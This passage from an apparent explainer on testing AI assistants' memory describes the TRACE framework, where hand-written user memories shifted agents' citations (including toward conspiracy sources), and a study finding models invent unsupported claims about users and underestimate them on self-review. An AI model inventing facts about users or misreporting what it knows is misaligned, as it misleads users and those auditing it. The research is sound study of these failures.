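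Tests should also score adverts and answers separately, because memory could influence one without the other. Search Engine Land reports that when an advert appeared below a ChatGPT answer, the answer cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases, which suggests that the two mostly come from separate processes.

### What TRACE can isolate

Hagar's experiment on the sources that AI agents cite used a framework called TRACE, which replaces the commercial product with software the researcher controls and so avoids several of these problems. The researcher connects a language model to an open-source agent program and writes the memory by hand. This lets the researcher vary the memory while keeping the instructions, the tools and even the search results the same. Each run starts in a fresh workspace, so one run can't contaminate the next. The researcher can repeat each run many times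 and shuffle the order, which guards against changes a company makes to its model during the experiment.

TRACE also records the full text sent to the model, so a researcher can confirm that a memory reached the model instead of guessing from the answer. It separates four stages that an outsider testing ChatGPT sees only as a combined effect: what a memory contains, when the system retrieves it, how the system words it, and where the system places it in the model's input.

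Hagar ran 3,000 trials on six models, using questions about the 2026 midterms. Apart from the effect of preferring a publisher, a memory that the user was a Republican shifted citations to the right, as did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The memory of distrust also raised citations of sources expressing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, though this increase varied a lot between models.

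These results are good evidence that one remembered sentence can change an answer. They can't show whether ChatGPT would have saved that sentence to memory or retrieved it for a given question. A similar trial could give the models a memory about debt or an illness and then send an ambiguous request for advice. If the memory had no effect, a null result on the commercial product might mean only that the model doesn't use such memories. If it had a large effect, a null result would suggest that the product had not stored or retrieved the fact.

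### Asking the assistant what it knows

Asking an assistant "What do you know about me?" is a poor substitute for these tests because the model may leave things out or make things up. If it can see only part of its stored data, it can't report the rest, and it may not have access to the advertising system's records at all.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how well models recognise their own unsupported claims about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked for things such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's apartment. Each model then reviewed its own response and marked the claims that the facts didn't support. An independent model judged the same claims, and in a sample of 400 it agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

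The judge found that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims lacked adequate support. Some of this is due to the tasks, since describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires inventing details. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative task and 27% for the most concrete one.

The models' own estimates of how many of their claims were unsupported could be far too low. Qwen3-8B's estimate was 13%, while the judge counted 48.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's was 20.1%, while the judge counted 45.1%. Across the 12 models, those with the lowest estimates tended to have the highest rates by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60. This result is tentative because there were so few models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. It is still a good reason not to choose an assistant because its own estimate is low.

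Self-review was more useful for comparing claims by the same model. When a model reviewed one supported and one unsupported claim of its own, it ranked them correctly between 58% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help a company filter out unsupported memories before saving them, but it is too unreliable to show a particular user whether the assistant has inferred her illness.

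Sun and colleagues tested claims that models made up from a few facts, not facts that a commercial assistant had stored, so the figures don't measure how often ChatGPT misreports its memory. But they do show why a confident reply proves little. If the assistant tells the woman that it knows she is in debt, it may be guessing from the way she asked, and a saved memory could still influence its next answer even if it denies knowing anything about her finances.

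Reading the stored records is better than asking the model to describe them. ChatGPT users can review and delete saved memories, and participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained theirs through a legal request for their data. Even these records may be incomplete. Google's settings page listed no interests for browsers receiving adverts for drug rehabilitation, and a list of memories could likewise omit information the advertising system uses. Comparing the records with the results of a randomised probe test would show whether the assistant uses information missing from the records.
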